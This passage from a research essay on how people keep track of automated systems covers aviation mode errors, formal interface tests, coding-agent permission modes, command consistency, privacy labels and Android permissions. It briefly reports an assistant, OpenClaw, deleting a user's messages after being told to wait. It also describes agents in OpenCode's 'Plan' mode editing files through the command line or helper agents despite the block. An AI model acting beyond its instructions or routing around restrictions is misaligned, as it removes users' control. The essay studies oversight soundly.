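Sarter and Woods illustrate the danger with a crash at Bangalore in 1990. The pilot put the aircraft into a mode called open descent without realising it. In that mode the engines idle and the autopilot maintains speed by descending, ignoring any altitude limits the crew have programmed. One of the three ways to enter the mode was indirect. If the aircraft was within 200 feet of its target altitude and levelling off, choosing a lower altitude also put it into open descent. Sarter and Woods infer that the pilot did not know the aircraft was that close to its target, so he did not expect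 a mode change or look for one. The crew discovered the change only ten seconds before impact.

People lose track more easily when they share the controls, because one person's input may change what another person's next input does. Sarter and Woods considered requiring everyone, human and machine, to agree to each input, but thought this would defeat the purpose of sharing the work. They had more hope for displays that show the automation's recent history and what it will do next, and for signalling mode changes by sound or touch when a person's eyes are busy.

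An assistant's mode can change without its owner doing anything, for similar reasons. A temporary permission expires, an update changes a default, or a partner changes a setting on another phone. If OpenClaw did lose Summer Yue's instruction to wait, it switched from suggesting deletions to carrying them out even though she hadn't touched a control.

### A test for hidden meanings

Designers can look for such traps before anyone uses the machine. In *On abstractions and simplifications in the design of human-automation interfaces*, Heymann and Degani describe a five-step test of whether the display and manual give people enough information.

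1. Describe the machine as a set of states, with arrows for the events that take it from one state to another. Some events come from the user, and others happen automatically.
2. Decide which differences between states matter to the user, and group the states accordingly. The user must always be able to tell which group the machine is in and which group it is about to enter.
3. Describe the user's picture of the machine in the same way, using only what the display and manual provide. It will have fewer states and leave out events that the user cannot see.
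4. Start the machine and the picture together. For every event that can happen, move both of them and write down the pair of states they reach. Carry on until no new pairs appear.
5. Check the pairs. An error state is a pair in which the picture puts the machine in the wrong group. A blocking state is one in which the machine can make a visible change that has no counterpart in the picture.

The reverse of a blocking state, in which the user's picture of the machine includes a step the machine cannot take, is also worth checking for.

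Suppose an email assistant has a single action for outgoing messages, "send". In draft mode, "send" puts the message in the drafts folder for the user to review, and in live mode it sends the message. The software switches itself from draft to live mode after the user has accepted a certain number of drafts unchanged, and the main screen does not show which mode is on.

This assistant has four states: a message ready on the draft setting, a message ready on the live setting, a message in drafts, and a message sent. The user has seen only drafts so far and has a picture with two states, "ready" and "in drafts". The difference that matters to the user is whether a message is ready, in drafts or gone. Running the assistant and the picture together produces this sequence:

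| Event | Assistant | User's picture | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Ready, draft setting | Ready | They agree |
| Assistant uses "send" | In drafts | In drafts | They agree |
| Assistant writes the next message | Ready, draft setting | Ready | They agree |
| Setting changes unseen | Ready, live setting | Ready | They agree, for now |
| Assistant uses "send" | Sent | In drafts | Error state |
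| Recipient replies | Reply received | No such step from "in drafts" | Blocking state |

Once the message has gone, the user also expects to open the draft and correct it, which the assistant cannot do. The user's mistake starts one event before the error state, when the setting changes. At that point, the user is still right that a message is ready, but is already wrong about what the next "send" will do.

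A short trial of the assistant would probably miss this fault, because the first few messages go exactly as the user expects. The test catches it by following every possible event, however rare.

Adding a line to the manual saying that "send" sometimes drafts and sometimes sends is not enough to fix the problem. The user's picture of the assistant would then be true, but they still could not tell which would happen next. Three other changes would work. The screen could show the setting and announce when it changes, so the user could follow all four states. The company could remove the live setting, leaving an assistant that only drafts and has two states. Or it could drop the setting and replace "send" with two actions, "save draft" and "send now". That assistant would have one more action than the original but three states instead of four.

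### The simplest picture that is still correct

A picture that showed everything would always pass the test, but nobody could follow it, so Heymann and Degani also give a method for finding the smallest picture that passes. They demonstrate it on a vehicle transmission with three speeds. Low has three internal settings, medium has two and high has three, for a total of eight. The driver changes speed with a lever, and the transmission moves between the internal settings automatically. The driver needs to know only which speed the vehicle is in and which one it will enter next.

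A display with one state for each of the three speeds fails because pushing the lever up from low usually leads to medium, but leads to high from the third internal setting. Heymann and Degani also try splitting low into two states, one from which the lever leads to medium and another from which it leads to high. But after one automatic shift, the display moves to the second of these states, so the driver expects high, while the transmission is only in its second internal setting and goes to medium.

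Their method avoids this guesswork by working out which states a user can safely treat as the same. It starts with a table of every pair of states, 28 pairs for the transmission. The designer first rules out the pairs whose states belong to different speeds, which leaves seven. For each remaining pair, the designer then checks every event that can happen in both states. If an event leads to two states that the user has to tell apart, the user has to tell the original pair apart as well.

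The first pass separates the third low setting from the other two, because pushing the lever up leads to high from the third and to medium from the others. The second pass separates the first and second low settings. The lever does the same thing in both, but an automatic shift takes the first to the second and the second to the third, where the lever's effects differ. Further passes separate nothing more, so the two medium settings can share one state in the picture, and so can the three high ones. Each low setting needs its own state, which makes five states in the smallest adequate picture.

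In the last step, the picture can omit events that never change anything the user has to know, and combine events that always have the same consequences. In a second example, Heymann and Degani reduce an abstract machine with nine states and 25 transitions to five states and 16 transitions. Sometimes the method produces several smallest pictures, and the designer chooses among them on other grounds, such as which is easiest to display.

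In the email example, the two "ready" states look alike on the screen, but "send" produces drafts in one and a sent message in the other. The method would treat them as separate states, so a correct picture of that assistant needs at least four. Better wording on the screen could make the four states easier to learn, but the company would have to change what the assistant does to reduce their number.

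The method identifies what people need to know but not how to show it, and Heymann and Degani accept that its pictures may not be intuitive. It also assumes that each event in each state has one definite result. A language model choosing what to do next does not meet this condition, but the software that carries out its actions often can. A designer could therefore use the method to check what "send" does under each setting, but not to predict whether the assistant will choose to send. Researchers have continued to use formal models to analyse accidents. In *Analyses of the Boeing 737MAX Accidents*, Barshi, Degani and colleagues apply them to two fatal crashes in which crews could not overcome the effects of software meant to make the aircraft handle like its predecessor.

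Even people who have a correct picture of a machine may not remember it when they need it. Three of Sarter and Woods's pilots could explain the automatic throttle but still left out the step that mattered. Passing the test is therefore a minimum requirement for a display, and it takes an experiment with users to find out whether people can work with it.

### When having fewer actions helps

The number of things a user has to tell apart is a better guide to how easily they will lose track of a machine than the number of actions it can take. Removing an action helps when it removes one of those distinctions. For example, if an email assistant can move messages to the trash but cannot delete them permanently, its owner knows that any deleted message can be recovered. Every later deletion is easier to judge because the owner no longer has to work out which kind it is.

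Removing an action does harm when another action takes over its job and so does different things at different times. Merging "draft" and "send" into one action with a setting, for example, would shorten the assistant's list but make it harder to supervise. The A320's shared knob for angle and rate had the same weakness. Separate knobs would have made the panel more crowded, but each would have had only one function.

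This supports the part of the hypothesis that each action should have one effect, but weakens the part that there should be few actions. It also suggests that before removing a tool, a company could list what the remaining tools will have to do in its place, and under which settings. However, neither the pilots nor the formal examples compare the two approaches directly. An experiment would have to give one group a single action with a setting and another group two separate actions, then count how often each group wrongly predicted what would happen next.

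### Permission modes in coding agents

Coding agents, which write and run software, are a current example of machines with few controls that have several meanings. Their users typically choose among two to four modes that determine what the agent may do and when it must ask. *AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) measured what the modes of OpenAI's Codex, the open-source OpenCode and Google's Gemini CLI actually allow.

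The researchers listed 599 outcomes, such as deleting a file outside the project folder or reading a file of login details. For each of 13 configurations, they inspected the source code and ran experiments in simulated environments to find out whether the product could bring about each outcome. They also worked out whether the agent could do so alone or needed the user, an AI reviewer or both. The table gives the results for six of the configurations.

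| Product and mode | Outcomes possible, of 599 | Of these, outcomes that need the user |
|---|---|---|
| Codex, Ask for approval | 597 | 279 |
| Codex, Approve for me | 597 | 0 |
| Codex, Full Access | 599 | 0 |
| Gemini CLI, Default | 552 | 473 |
| Gemini CLI, Auto-edit | 552 | 382 |
| Gemini CLI, Yolo | 552 | 7 |

The main effect of Codex's "Full Access" mode is to let the agent act without a second participant. In "Ask for approval" mode, the agent can bring about 318 of the 599 listed outcomes (53 per cent) by itself and needs the user for another 279. In "Approve for me", an AI reviewer takes the user's place for those 279. "Full Access" lets the agent bring about all 599 alone, but only two of these are impossible in "Ask for approval" mode. A user who thinks of the modes as small, medium and large amounts of access, as the name "Full Access" suggests, has misunderstood what the control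 changes.

As in Heymann and Degani's method, whether two modes count as the same depends on what the user needs to know. Gemini CLI's Default, Auto-edit and Yolo modes are identical to someone who only needs to know what the program could do, but very different to someone who needs to know whether it will ask first, because it must ask about 473 outcomes in one mode and seven in another. A screen that shows only the mode's name doesn't tell the user what the program could do or whether it will ask first.

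The name "Plan", which both OpenCode and Gemini CLI give to a mode, is even more misleading. A user could reasonably expect an agent in this mode to propose changes without making any. In Gemini CLI, Plan removes access to the command line and cuts the number of possible outcomes from 552 to 76. OpenCode's Plan blocks the agent's usual file-editing tool but leaves it the command line, which it can use to change the same files. The agent can also pass work to helper agents that have the command line, so OpenCode can bring about the same 537 outcomes in Plan as in its normal Build mode, and it doesn't need the user for any of them.

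By Heymann and Degani's test, a user who believes that OpenCode cannot change files in Plan mode has an incomplete understanding of the program, because that understanding would not explain a file changing. The names of OpenCode's helper agents can mislead users in the same way. The helper called Explore is meant to look through code, but it can bring about all 537 outcomes by itself. Chen and colleagues conclude that blocking one route to an outcome makes no difference if the same participants can still use another.

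These figures describe what is possible, not what usually happens. OpenCode may well change fewer files in Plan mode, because that mode directs the agent towards planning. The measurements also apply to particular versions of the products and count a trivial outcome as much as a catastrophic one. The researchers may have missed some routes, in which case the agents can do more than the figures indicate, or can do the same things with fewer participants.

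Chen and colleagues tested software and supplied the approval decisions themselves, so their results do not show how many users misread a mode. Shome and colleagues came closer to observing mode confusion, because some of their participants misread Operator's request that they take over its browser, but they did not measure how often people were wrong about the agent's mode. The reasons to expect mode confusion among users of AI agents are therefore indirect. Trained pilots experience it, and agents have the features that cause it.

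Researchers could use Sarter and Woods's approach to measure directly how well people keep track of an assistant's mode. Participants could supervise an assistant for an hour of ordinary errands while the researchers changed its mode partway through, sometimes with a clear announcement and sometimes with only a small change on the screen. At quiet moments, the researchers would ask participants whether the assistant would send its next message without their approval, then compare each answer with what the software would really do. In a second session, people who had learned "Plan" in one product could switch to another product where the same word permits much more.

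## Does it help when the same action has the same name and effect everywhere?

Someone who has learned that "Plan" in Gemini CLI takes away the agent's access to the command line will probably expect "Plan" in OpenCode to do the same, but it doesn't. If the word had the same effect in both products, they would have to learn it only once. In the 1980s, when people operated many programs by typing commands, psychologists studied how this kind of consistency reduces what people have to learn, and some found ways to estimate the reduction in advance.

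### Counting what there is to learn

Payne and Green (1986), in *Task-Action Grammars*, estimate how hard a set of commands is to learn by counting the rules a person needs to produce all of them. They describe each task by its features, such as the operation and the object it applies to, and write the smallest set of rules that maps those features to the right command. One rule can cover many tasks if their commands follow the same pattern. A rule can also draw on what people already know. For example, "use the ordinary English word for the direction" covers UP, DOWN and RIGHT, so the three words don't need separate rules.

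One of their examples is a message system for which Scapin compared two sets of commands in 1982. Both sets have 13 commands, such as FILE MESSAGE RECEIVED, and differ only in their verbs.

| Operation | Commands | Verbs in the consistent set | Verbs in the inconsistent set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send | 2 | SEND | SEND, TRANSMIT |
| File | 3 | FILE | FILE, CLASSIFY, STORE |
| Create | 4 | CREATE | WRITE, FORM, MAKE, TAKE |
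| Modify | 4 | MODIFY | CORRECT, MODIFY, TRANSFORM, CHANGE |

To use the consistent set, a person has to learn two rules: put the verb before the object, and use the ordinary word for the operation. The inconsistent set has the same rule about order, but it also needs a rule for each of its 13 verbs, because a learner has no way to work out that you "form" a group but "make" a reference. That makes 14 rules instead of two, not counting the names of the objects, which are the same in both sets. Scapin found an advantage for the consistent set, as we would expect from this difference.

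Consistency also lets people work out commands they have never seen. Someone who knows CREATE GROUP and MODIFY REFERENCE can guess MODIFY GROUP. A supervisor would guess in the same way when an agent starts work in an unfamiliar service.

Good names do not make up for inconsistent effects. Green and Payne had earlier studied a commercial text editor in which control-F and control-B moved the cursor forward or back by one character, while escape-F and escape-B moved it by a word. But control-V showed the next screen and escape-V the previous one, so switching from control to escape changed the distance in one case and the direction in the other. In their experiment, people found it easier to learn a version in which control always meant forward and escape always meant backward, even though its letters stood for nothing. A version that followed a single principle and also used meaningful letters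 was the easiest to learn.

Uniformity also has to follow distinctions that people already make. In a 1985 experiment by Payne, people learned to run a toy computer system for a lost property office, which let them ask about missing items, send messages to colleagues and play games. The easiest version used one word order for every command. A second version used a different order for each of the three activities. A third used only two orders but split similar commands between them, so a question about a lost dog used one order and a question about a lost car used the other. People found the third version harder than the second.

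Payne and Green's method predicts that result if the analyst counts the rules that fix the overall form of a command, which they treat as the most important rules. The three versions need one, three and eight of these rules. This suggests that a standard for agents would help ordinary people more if it grouped actions by purpose than if it grouped them by how programmers build them, even if the programmers' version looked tidier.

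The people in these experiments gave commands, and the researchers varied what they had to type. A supervisor only has to recognise an action, which is usually easier than producing its name. Most people would understand TRANSMIT MESSAGE RECEIVED on a screen even if they wouldn't have thought to type it. Consistent names therefore probably help a supervisor less than they help a typist. But consistent effects should matter at least as much to a supervisor, because one who is wrong about what "delete" does may approve something that cannot be undone.

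### Taking knowledge to a second program

David Kieras and Peter Polson gave a related account of what people carry over from one program to another. They described a user's knowledge as a list of if-then rules, such as "if the goal is to delete a word and the cursor is on it, press this key". Users don't have to relearn a rule that works in both programs, so the effort of learning the second program should depend mainly on how many of its rules are new. If two email programs need 25 rules each and share 18, someone who knows the first has only seven rules to learn for the second, instead of 25.

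Such counts depend on who writes the rules. Payne and Green note that Kieras and Polson took the structure of tasks from the training manual, whereas they themselves look for the shortest description. A user may not have found that description. In the drawing program MacDraw, holding down SHIFT while drawing a shape produces a special case, such as a square instead of a rectangle, and holding it down while moving a shape restricts the movement to certain angles. Payne and Green had believed that the key did nothing special during a move, and discovered the pattern only by writing out the rules. They argue that people can benefit from consistency without being able to describe it, which is surely true of the grammar of their own language. But the designers' consistency had not helped these two specialists discover what SHIFT does during a move.

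Knowledge can also carry over when it shouldn't. If a familiar action has a different effect in the new program, users will predict the wrong result and have no particular reason to doubt their prediction. The pilots who expected a second press of the approach button to switch the mode off made this mistake. A partial standard could make such mistakes more common. If "delete" is reversible in nine services and permanent in a tenth, people will be less careful with the tenth than if they had no expectations about it.

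### When consistency gets in the way

Grudin (1989), in *The case against user interface consistency*, argues that consistency is an unreliable guide and that designers would often do better to study people's work. His summary, which the cognitive scientist Donald Norman (1989) posted under the title *consistency*, gives the example of a numeric keypad. A proposed international standard put the plus, minus, times and divide keys in that order along the top row, because people learn them in that order. But people entering figures mostly use zero, ENTER and plus. The proposal put plus as far as possible from the other two, which would have slowed their typing and caused more mistakes.

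Grudin also objects that the advice to "be consistent" leaves open what a design should be consistent with. A designer could abbreviate two dozen command names by cutting them short or dropping their vowels, among other ways, and any of these may be best for some set of tasks. Developers tend to make the screen consistent with the structure of the underlying software, which may conflict with how users see their work. He writes that much of a good consultant's job is to argue against this kind of consistency.

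Payne's lost property experiment supports much of this, because people gained little from a pattern that didn't match their own categories. But it also suggests that consistency helps when it follows the user's view of the task. Norman similarly regards consistency as one design rule among several, and thinks designers should break it where it conflicts with a more important one.

The keypad example also applies less to agents than to keyboards, because the drawback is that a person enters figures more slowly, and an agent doesn't enter them by hand. A uniform set of tools may still be worse for the agent's own work, for instance if it needs three calls where a specialised tool would need one, but that is separate from whether the supervisor understands what the agent is doing. Grudin also makes an exception for designers who know little about their users and those users' work, for whom consistency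 is a good rule of thumb. The company behind a general-purpose assistant is often in that position, because it has to serve accountants, students and grandparents across many different services.

How long people use a system matters too. *Consistency vs. Multiplicity in Interface Design* reports experiments in which some people learned one interface and others learned three for the same work. People with one interface did better at first, but after extended use those with three overtook them because they had learned to choose the interface that suited each task. A single interface therefore puts experts at a disadvantage, but ordinary people who check on an assistant for a few minutes a week may never get enough practice to benefit from having several.

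### A nutrition label for privacy

Privacy policies are closer than typed commands to the screen of an AI assistant, because they tell ordinary people what a company may do on its own with their information. Patrick Kelley and three colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University designed a standard "nutrition label" for these policies. Their summary of how they tested it appears in the Future of Privacy Forum's *Privacy Papers for Policy Makers* (2010).

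The label is a table with a row for each type of information, such as contact details or cookies, and columns for the ways a company might use or share it. Each cell holds one of four symbols, which show whether the company does this, does it unless the customer opts out, does it only if the customer opts in, or does not do it.

The researchers recruited 764 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk and paid them 75 cents each for about 15 minutes. Each person saw only one of five formats, which the table below describes. The group sizes come from Privacy Patterns' *Privacy Labels*, an online guide for designers.

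| Format | Layout | Wording | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard label | Table | Standard | 188 |
| Short standard label | Table with some text | Standard | 167 |
| Short standard text | Text | Standard | 169 |
| Full policy | Text | The company's own | 162 |
| Layered policy | Summary leading to the full text | Mostly the company's own | 78 |

Participants answered 15 questions that each required finding one fact, combining two facts, or comparing two companies. People with any of the three standard formats answered significantly more questions correctly than people with the full policy. They were also 26 to 32 per cent faster than the full-policy group and 22 per cent faster than the layered-policy group.

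The short standard text did better than the full policy on both accuracy and speed, even though it had no table. People therefore do not need a table to benefit, which at least partly separates the effect of the wording from the effect of the table. Kelley and colleagues conclude that success came from standardising the whole policy, not only from putting it in a table.

However, the standard text was also much shorter than the full policy. Kelley (2012), in *Thesis Defense Slides*, credits a combination of clear structure, explicit mention of information the company does not use, standard terms, and definitions of those terms. No group saw the company's own words in a table or in an equally short summary. The experiment is therefore good evidence for the whole package, but weaker evidence for uniform wording alone.

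Even with the package, people still had difficulty with questions that required them to combine facts or compare companies. After the questions about a single policy, people in all five groups said they were confident they had understood it, although their scores differed. A company therefore could not find out which format works by asking customers whether the policy was clear. *A Comparative Study of Online Privacy Policies and Formats*, an earlier study of 749 people by McDonald, Reeder and colleagues, found that standardised formats were faster to use but that people could not reliably understand companies' practices in any format. A guide for businesses by the Behavioural Insights Team (2019), a British organisation that applies behavioural research to policy, lists summary tables and simpler language among techniques with "mixed evidence".

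These studies changed only the descriptions of what companies did, just as redesigning an approval screen would change only the description of an action. They also paid people to read the descriptions, whereas most people skip privacy policies. Phone makers later showed standard lists of permissions to people who wanted to install a game and had no such reason to read them.

### Standard parts, wrong combinations

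In trigger-action programming, ordinary people use a standard vocabulary both to read instructions and to give them. Services such as IFTTT ("if this, then that") let users choose a trigger and an action from menus to make a rule, such as "if it starts to rain, send me a message". The triggers and actions have fixed names and effects, roughly as in the standardisation hypothesis, so the mistakes users still make are a guide to what a shared vocabulary cannot prevent.

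Huang and Cakmak (2015), in *Supporting mental model accuracy in trigger-action programming*, distinguish triggers and actions by how they behave over time. A trigger can be an event, such as rain starting, or a state, such as rain falling. An action can be over at once, such as sending a message; take a while and then finish, such as brewing coffee; or have an effect that lasts until something reverses it, such as switching on a light. In two user studies, they found that people interpreted the same rules inconsistently and made errors when writing rules for a given purpose.

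Two people can read the rule "if I am at home, turn on the heating" differently. One may expect the heating to come on when they arrive and stay on until they switch it off, while the other may expect it to go off when they leave. They agree on what "at home" and "turn on the heating" mean but disagree about what "if" means. A standing rule for an assistant can be ambiguous in the same way. An assistant told "If I'm on holiday, answer my mail" could start on the first day of the holiday and never stop.

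*How Users Interpret Bugs in Trigger-Action Programming* (Brackenbury et al., 2019) tested whether people could predict what ready-made rules would do, including some rules with bugs. Most of the kinds of bug tested made a rule's behaviour harder to predict. This is a problem for supervision, because people most need to predict a rule correctly when it is about to do something they don't want.

Restricting how people can combine the parts does not eliminate errors either. In *TAPping into Mental Models with Blocks*, Rough and Quigley (2017) gave people visual blocks that fit together only in permitted ways, and still observed slips and mistakes. Such blocks can stop someone from putting an action where a trigger belongs, but people can still choose the wrong action.

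Zancanaro and colleagues (2022) had more success with changes to the language of the rules. In an observational study, replacing the general "if" with WHEN for events and WHILE for states helped participants tell the two apart. In another study, they found some evidence that explicitly describing how the system evaluates and activates rules helped people spot rules that would not do what was intended. The first change makes the vocabulary slightly larger, but an extra word can be worth learning if it removes an ambiguity, as with separate "save draft" and "send now" actions.

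Rules that are each correct can also cause problems in combination. Suppose a user has the assistant forward every email containing the word "invoice" to an accountant, whose automatic reply reads "Thank you for your invoice". The assistant forwards the reply, receives another, and forwards that too. "Forward" has the same name and effect each time, and every line in the log is accurate, so the user has to look at the sequence of actions to notice the problem.

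### Who vouches for a tool's label?

MCP lets services attach four yes-or-no labels to their tools, in an attempt at a standard vocabulary for effects. The labels for destruction and repetition matter only for tools that change something, so the four can describe ten kinds of tool. If a service omits a label, the specification's default is the cautious answer: the tool may change things, may destroy them, may not be safe to repeat, and may interact with outside systems.

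The service that offers the tool also fills in its labels, and no independent body has to confirm them. Under the specification, applications must therefore treat the labels as untrusted unless they come from a trusted service. This protects the application from a false label, but an ordinary user still has to decide whether to trust the service.

Honest developers can also disagree about which labels apply. One might call `trash_message` destructive, while another would not because the email can be recovered. Even tools with identical labels can need quite different amounts of attention. `events_remove` is clearly destructive and probably also qualifies for the label for reaching outside, but a user who saw both labels would still not know that it emails every guest.

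The privacy label had the same weakness, since a company could fill in its table falsely. Kelley's experiment measured only whether people could read a label, not whether its contents were true. Nobody appears to have tested whether ordinary people understand MCP's four labels or make better decisions when they see them. Separate software could instead sort tools into a few plain-language categories.

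### A vocabulary for researchers

*How to Interpret Agent Behavior* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes a much larger vocabulary, Act-ONOMY, for classifying what agents do while they run. It divides 10 actions into 46 subactions, and those into 120 detailed categories. The ten actions are grounding, retrieval, reasoning, planning, evaluating, deciding, executing, reflecting, learning and memory. "Grounding" here means exchanging information with something outside the agent, such as a user, a tool or another agent.

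Gao and colleagues built the classification from 565 descriptions of agents' behaviour in 20 research papers. Six of the researchers reviewed the descriptions with help from a language model, and proposed, renamed and merged categories. Two of the six then separately classified 20 new sentences. Their agreement was 0.87 for the ten actions and 0.72 for the subactions, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. That is good agreement, but both people had helped to write the definitions.

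A language model can then apply the categories to the record of an agent's work. Gao and colleagues tried this on 100 records from each of three agent systems. Two of the systems, SWE-Agent and HyperAgent, were built to fix software problems, but their profiles differed. "Executing" made up 29.5 per cent of the labelled behaviour in SWE-Agent and 17.3 per cent in HyperAgent, which had a larger share of "reasoning". An engineer could use such a comparison to see where an agent spends its effort or gets stuck.

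Act-ONOMY standardises a description that software adds to the record afterwards, without restricting the agent or changing its tools. The model that adds the description can choose the wrong category. The intended readers are researchers, designers and engineers, and the reliability tests compare the researchers' labels with each other and with a language model's. It does not appear to have been tested with ordinary people.

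Ordinary people would probably find Act-ONOMY hard to use. Even the research papers often used "learning" and "reflecting" interchangeably, and Gao and colleagues kept the two apart to preserve what they call a subtle distinction. Most of the ten actions concern the agent's internal work, such as comparing options or revising a plan. Someone whose assistant handles their mail and money mainly needs to know which actions affect other people or cannot be undone. At the top level of Act-ONOMY, saving a draft and paying a plumber could both appear as "executing".

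## What happened when phones gave ordinary people a standard list of permissions?

Android, Google's operating system for phones, has already given ordinary people a standard list of what apps may do, and it now runs on more than three billion devices. An app's developer must declare which protected resources the app may use, such as the camera or the contacts list, using names that Android supplies. Android also restricts apps to the permissions they have, so an app without permission to send text messages cannot send them.

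Studies of Android can show how well people used the standard list of permissions, but not whether they would have done worse without it, because no comparable group of owners had the same phones with a shorter list or none.

### The list on the installation screen

In its early years, Android showed people an app's permissions once, just before installation. *Android Permissions* (Felt, Ha and colleagues, 2012) describes the screen when Android had 134 permissions. Large headings named broad categories, such as "Your personal information". Under each heading, smaller labels named specific permissions, such as "Read contact data", and tapping a label opened a longer explanation. The owner could either accept all the permissions or cancel the installation.

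The researchers wanted to know whether people noticed the list, understood it and acted on it. They surveyed 308 Android users in the United States and Canada, recruited through in-app advertisements, and then interviewed 25 people from the San Francisco area in a coffee shop. The interviewees used their own phones, and the researchers did not tell them the study was about security.

| | Online survey | Laboratory study |
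|---|---|---|
| Looked at the permissions | 17.5% said they had at their last installation | 4 of 24 did while the researchers watched |
| Understood them | 2.6% answered all three questions correctly | 6 of 25 explained at least 70% of one app's permissions correctly |
| Had ever rejected an app over them | 56.7% said they had | 5 of 25 could give details |

The researchers measured attention by asking the interviewees to find and install a coupon app while talking through what they were doing. Once someone had passed the permissions page, the interviewer asked what had been on it. Ten people had not looked but knew the page listed permissions, and another ten did not know the list existed. Nearly all of them had read other users' reviews. Three of those who knew about the list said they had stopped reading it.

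In the survey's comprehension questions, respondents saw a permission and selected what it would let an app do. Only 21 per cent of answers included every right option and no wrong one, but that strict measure understates what people knew, since 53 per cent included at least one right option. People often knew roughly what a permission was about but misjudged how far it went.

The category headings caused many of these errors because, although they were short, plain and the same for every app, they were too broad. The permission to place phone calls appeared under "Services that cost you money", and 32 per cent of people thought it let an app charge their credit card, almost as many as the 35 per cent who thought it let the app make calls. In the interviews, one man read "Personal information" above the contacts permission and concluded that the app could see his passwords.

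Felt and colleagues also asked each interviewee whether an app they used could send text messages without their knowledge. The interviewees had just gone through the app's permissions one by one, and the permissions were on the screen. Nine of the 25 answered correctly, which is no better than guessing. Of the 21 whose app could not send messages, 11 thought it could, mostly because they assumed that some other permission, such as internet access, covered it. One of the 11 had done some Android programming but did not know whether Android had a separate permission for texting, so he could not infer anything from its absence on the screen.

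The survey figure of 56.7 per cent probably overstates the effect on installation, because people tend to exaggerate their caution and the respondents had just taken a quiz about permissions. The five interviewees who could describe a particular refusal are better evidence. Two of those five had understood very little of the permissions they were asked to explain, so they may have rejected harmless apps. Only two of the 25 interviewees had noticed permissions, understood them reasonably well and refused an app because of them. The researchers did not check whether the rejected apps were harmful, so we cannot work out a hit rate or a false-alarm rate.

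### A week of logged requests

Even someone who read and understood the whole list would have learned what an app could do but not when it would do it. To measure the difference, Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues (2015), in *Android Permissions Remystified*, modified Android to record each time an app tried to use a protected resource and whether the owner could see that the app was running. Thirty-six people used phones with this software as their main phones for a week.

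The phones logged 27 million requests, or more than 100,000 per person per day. Three-quarters of them came when the owner had no sign that the app was active, usually because the screen was off. Many requests were trivial, such as checking for an internet connection. But apps also used 12 sensitive permissions, including those for location, text messages and browser history, about 213 times an hour, which is too often for anyone to approve each use.

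The phones also took occasional screenshots when an app used one of the 12. At the end of the week, the owners looked at their screenshots and guessed which resource the app had been using. The software then showed them the answer and asked whether they would have prevented the access. They said they would have refused 35 per cent of 423 such accesses, and 30 of the 36 owners would have refused at least one. In about half of the refusals, they thought the app did not need the resource for what it was doing, and in about a third they considered the information too private.

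Refusals depended heavily on the situation. People would have blocked 29 per cent of requests from apps they could see or otherwise tell were running, but 43 per cent of those from apps running out of sight. The researchers also used statistical models to predict each decision. For requests made while the screen was on, the best model used the person, the app and whether the app was visible. Adding the type of permission made the model worse, after adjusting for the added complexity. The type of permission mattered more when the screen was off.

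This is a problem for a standard vocabulary because the vocabulary names the type of permission. A person may be happy for a weather app to read their location while they check the forecast but object to it doing so overnight, and "location" describes both. However, all the permissions in the model were sensitive, so the finding does not mean that people care as little about their text messages as about their screen brightness. The decisions were also hypothetical, and people may have been wrong about what an app needed.

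Wijesekera and colleagues used the same answers to test a rule under which the phone asks the owner the first time an app wants a resource and applies that answer from then on. Where the data included a second request by the same app for the same resource, the owner's first choice matched the later one only 51 per cent of the time. The match rose to 84 per cent when the researchers compared only requests where the app was visible both times or hidden both times. Permission and visibility together were therefore a much better basis for reusing a decision than the permission alone.

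### Ten names instead of 134

From 2015 Android began showing permission prompts during use instead of relying on the installation screen, as iPhones had since 2012. When an app first needs the camera, a prompt appears, and the owner can refuse and still use the app. Android grants low-risk permissions, such as internet access, without a prompt. It sorts the riskier ones into about ten named groups, each of which can cover several abilities, and the prompt describes the group.

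In *Can Systems Explain Permissions Better?*, Shen, Wei and colleagues (2021) tested whether people know what these groups cover. They showed real prompts to 359 Android and iPhone users, 78 per cent of whom had no education or work experience in computing. Each person saw prompts for four groups and ticked everything they thought an app could do after they tapped "Allow". Only 6.1 per cent got all four right. The table gives the share of fully correct answers for six of the Android groups.

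| Group | What the prompt asks to allow | Fully correct |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Access this device's location | 80.5% |
| SMS | Send and view SMS messages | 64.9% |
| Camera | Take pictures and record video | 55.7% |
| Storage | Access photos, media and files | 16.7% |
| Phone | Make and manage phone calls | 10.3% |
| Contacts | Access your contacts | 8.3% |

The Phone group of permissions also lets an app read the phone's unique identification number, which companies can use to track its owner. The prompt does not mention this, and more than three-quarters of people did not know it. About a quarter realised that allowing access to contacts also reveals the email address of the owner's Google account. Around 37 per cent overestimated the camera permission, thinking it let an app look through existing pictures, which a different permission controls.

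Shen and colleagues report that the more permissions a group contained, the less well people understood it. The correlation is strong (−0.885), but it compares only four group sizes and is not statistically significant. The scoring also exaggerates it, because full marks required ticking one correct option for Location on Android but five for Phone. The examples of hidden powers are better evidence against large groups than the correlation.

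Clearer choices seem to help people understand permissions. The iPhone's location prompt included the option "Allow only while in use", and 83 per cent of people understood that the alternative, "Always allow", let an app read their location in the background. In a 2013 study, before the prompt had this wording, only 17 per cent knew that apps in the background could have the same access as apps on the screen. The two studies were six years apart and asked different people different questions, so the wording may not explain the whole difference. But seeing the two options side by side would make each one much easier to understand.

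An app can also gain more permissions from a group after the owner has agreed to the first. Akanji, Egele and Stringhini (2026), in *Silent Consent, Persistent Risk*, installed test apps on phones running Android 16, gave each app one permission and then updated it to request another from the same group. In all nine groups they tested, Android granted the second permission without a prompt or a notification. In this way, an app that reads text messages to pick up login codes could gain permission to send messages.

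Google groups permissions to spare people repeated prompts. Akanji and colleagues found that, of 2.2 million apps with more than one version on record, 17 per cent had at some point added a permission within a group they already used. They measured what apps requested, so we don't know how many owners this affected or how many would have minded. The practice has become much rarer since 2016, but it can leave even an owner who understood the original prompt mistaken about what the app can do. The researchers' trial program for announcing such changes produced 23 notifications in 96 days on one phone, so keeping owners informed need not be a great burden.

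Most of these studies recruited people who were at least comfortable with an online survey. Pervez, Rahat and colleagues (2026), in *(Mis-)Informed Consent*, interviewed 34 factory workers in Lahore, Pakistan, who had difficulty reading text-heavy screens. Twenty-eight did not recall any app ever asking for permission, and 19 said they did not know why apps ask. Eight relied on relatives or shopkeepers to install apps for them, so someone else had probably answered the prompts.

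### What a shorter list could fix

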